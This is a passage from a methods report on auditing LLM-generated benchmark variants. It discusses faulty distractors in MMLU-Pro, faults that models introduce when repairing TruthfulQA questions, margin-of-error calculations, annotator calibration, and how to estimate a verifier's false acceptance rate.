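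Repairing questions automatically can add new faults. To make the test harder, MMLU-Pro added wrong options written by a language model. According to Balepur and colleagues, the share of questions in which a supposedly wrong option is also right rose from 10 percent in MMLU to 22 percent in MMLU-Pro. For example, one question asks how an element's atomic number changes, and the answer is "zero", but "does not change" is listed as a wrong option.

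They also asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Qwen 235B to repair TruthfulQA questions after telling them which faults to fix. Only 26 to 32 percent of the repaired questions had no writing faults, and 56 to 68 percent had a new fault. The exact numbers are uncertain because models counted the faults here too, and their agreement with people is moderate. Still, a pipeline that lets a model repair rejected variants should check the repaired variants as strictly as new ones.

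### What an audit should report

Auditors should report their sample size and how they chose the sample. If a share s of n variants is valid, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) ÷ n). For SAGE's 350 variants, the margin is 3.6 points. For the 50 variants of a single type, it is about 9 points at the average validity rate and 13 points if only two thirds are valid. A large overall sample can therefore be too small to show which types are faulty, and scenario refinement should get a larger sample than restatement.

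Results by type should also count each kind of fault separately. A variant that breaks the rule for its type but has a correct key makes the type scores harder to interpret, while a wrong key also lowers the total. With separate counts, readers can choose a realistic b for each fault and work out how much of the loss that fault explains.

The auditors also need calibration. Two trained annotators in the study by Balepur and colleagues agreed on just over 80 percent of their shared items, so part of any disagreement between a person and a verifier comes from the person. Including variants that earlier annotators had labelled in the audit would show whether the new auditors are stricter and, for SAGE, how many of the 47 rejections reflect a changed standard.

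Finally, the auditors should look at rejected candidates as well as accepted ones. Let k be the share of candidates that the verifier accepts, e the share of those that are invalid, and d the share of rejected candidates that are invalid. Then

false acceptance rate = k × e ÷ (k × e + (1 − k) × d).

SAGE's published figures give k and e but not d. The estimate that three quarters of the invalid variants pass implies a d of about 44 percent, which would mean that more than half of the candidates VariantQual discarded were good. Checking 100 of the discarded candidates would cost about $29 at the HellaSwag-Pro annotators' rate. Lee and colleagues report that, for a judge with a recall of 90 percent and a false acceptance rate of 30 percent, an interval less than ten points wide can require about 200 human labels, or fewer if the labels are collected where the judge's error rates are least certain.
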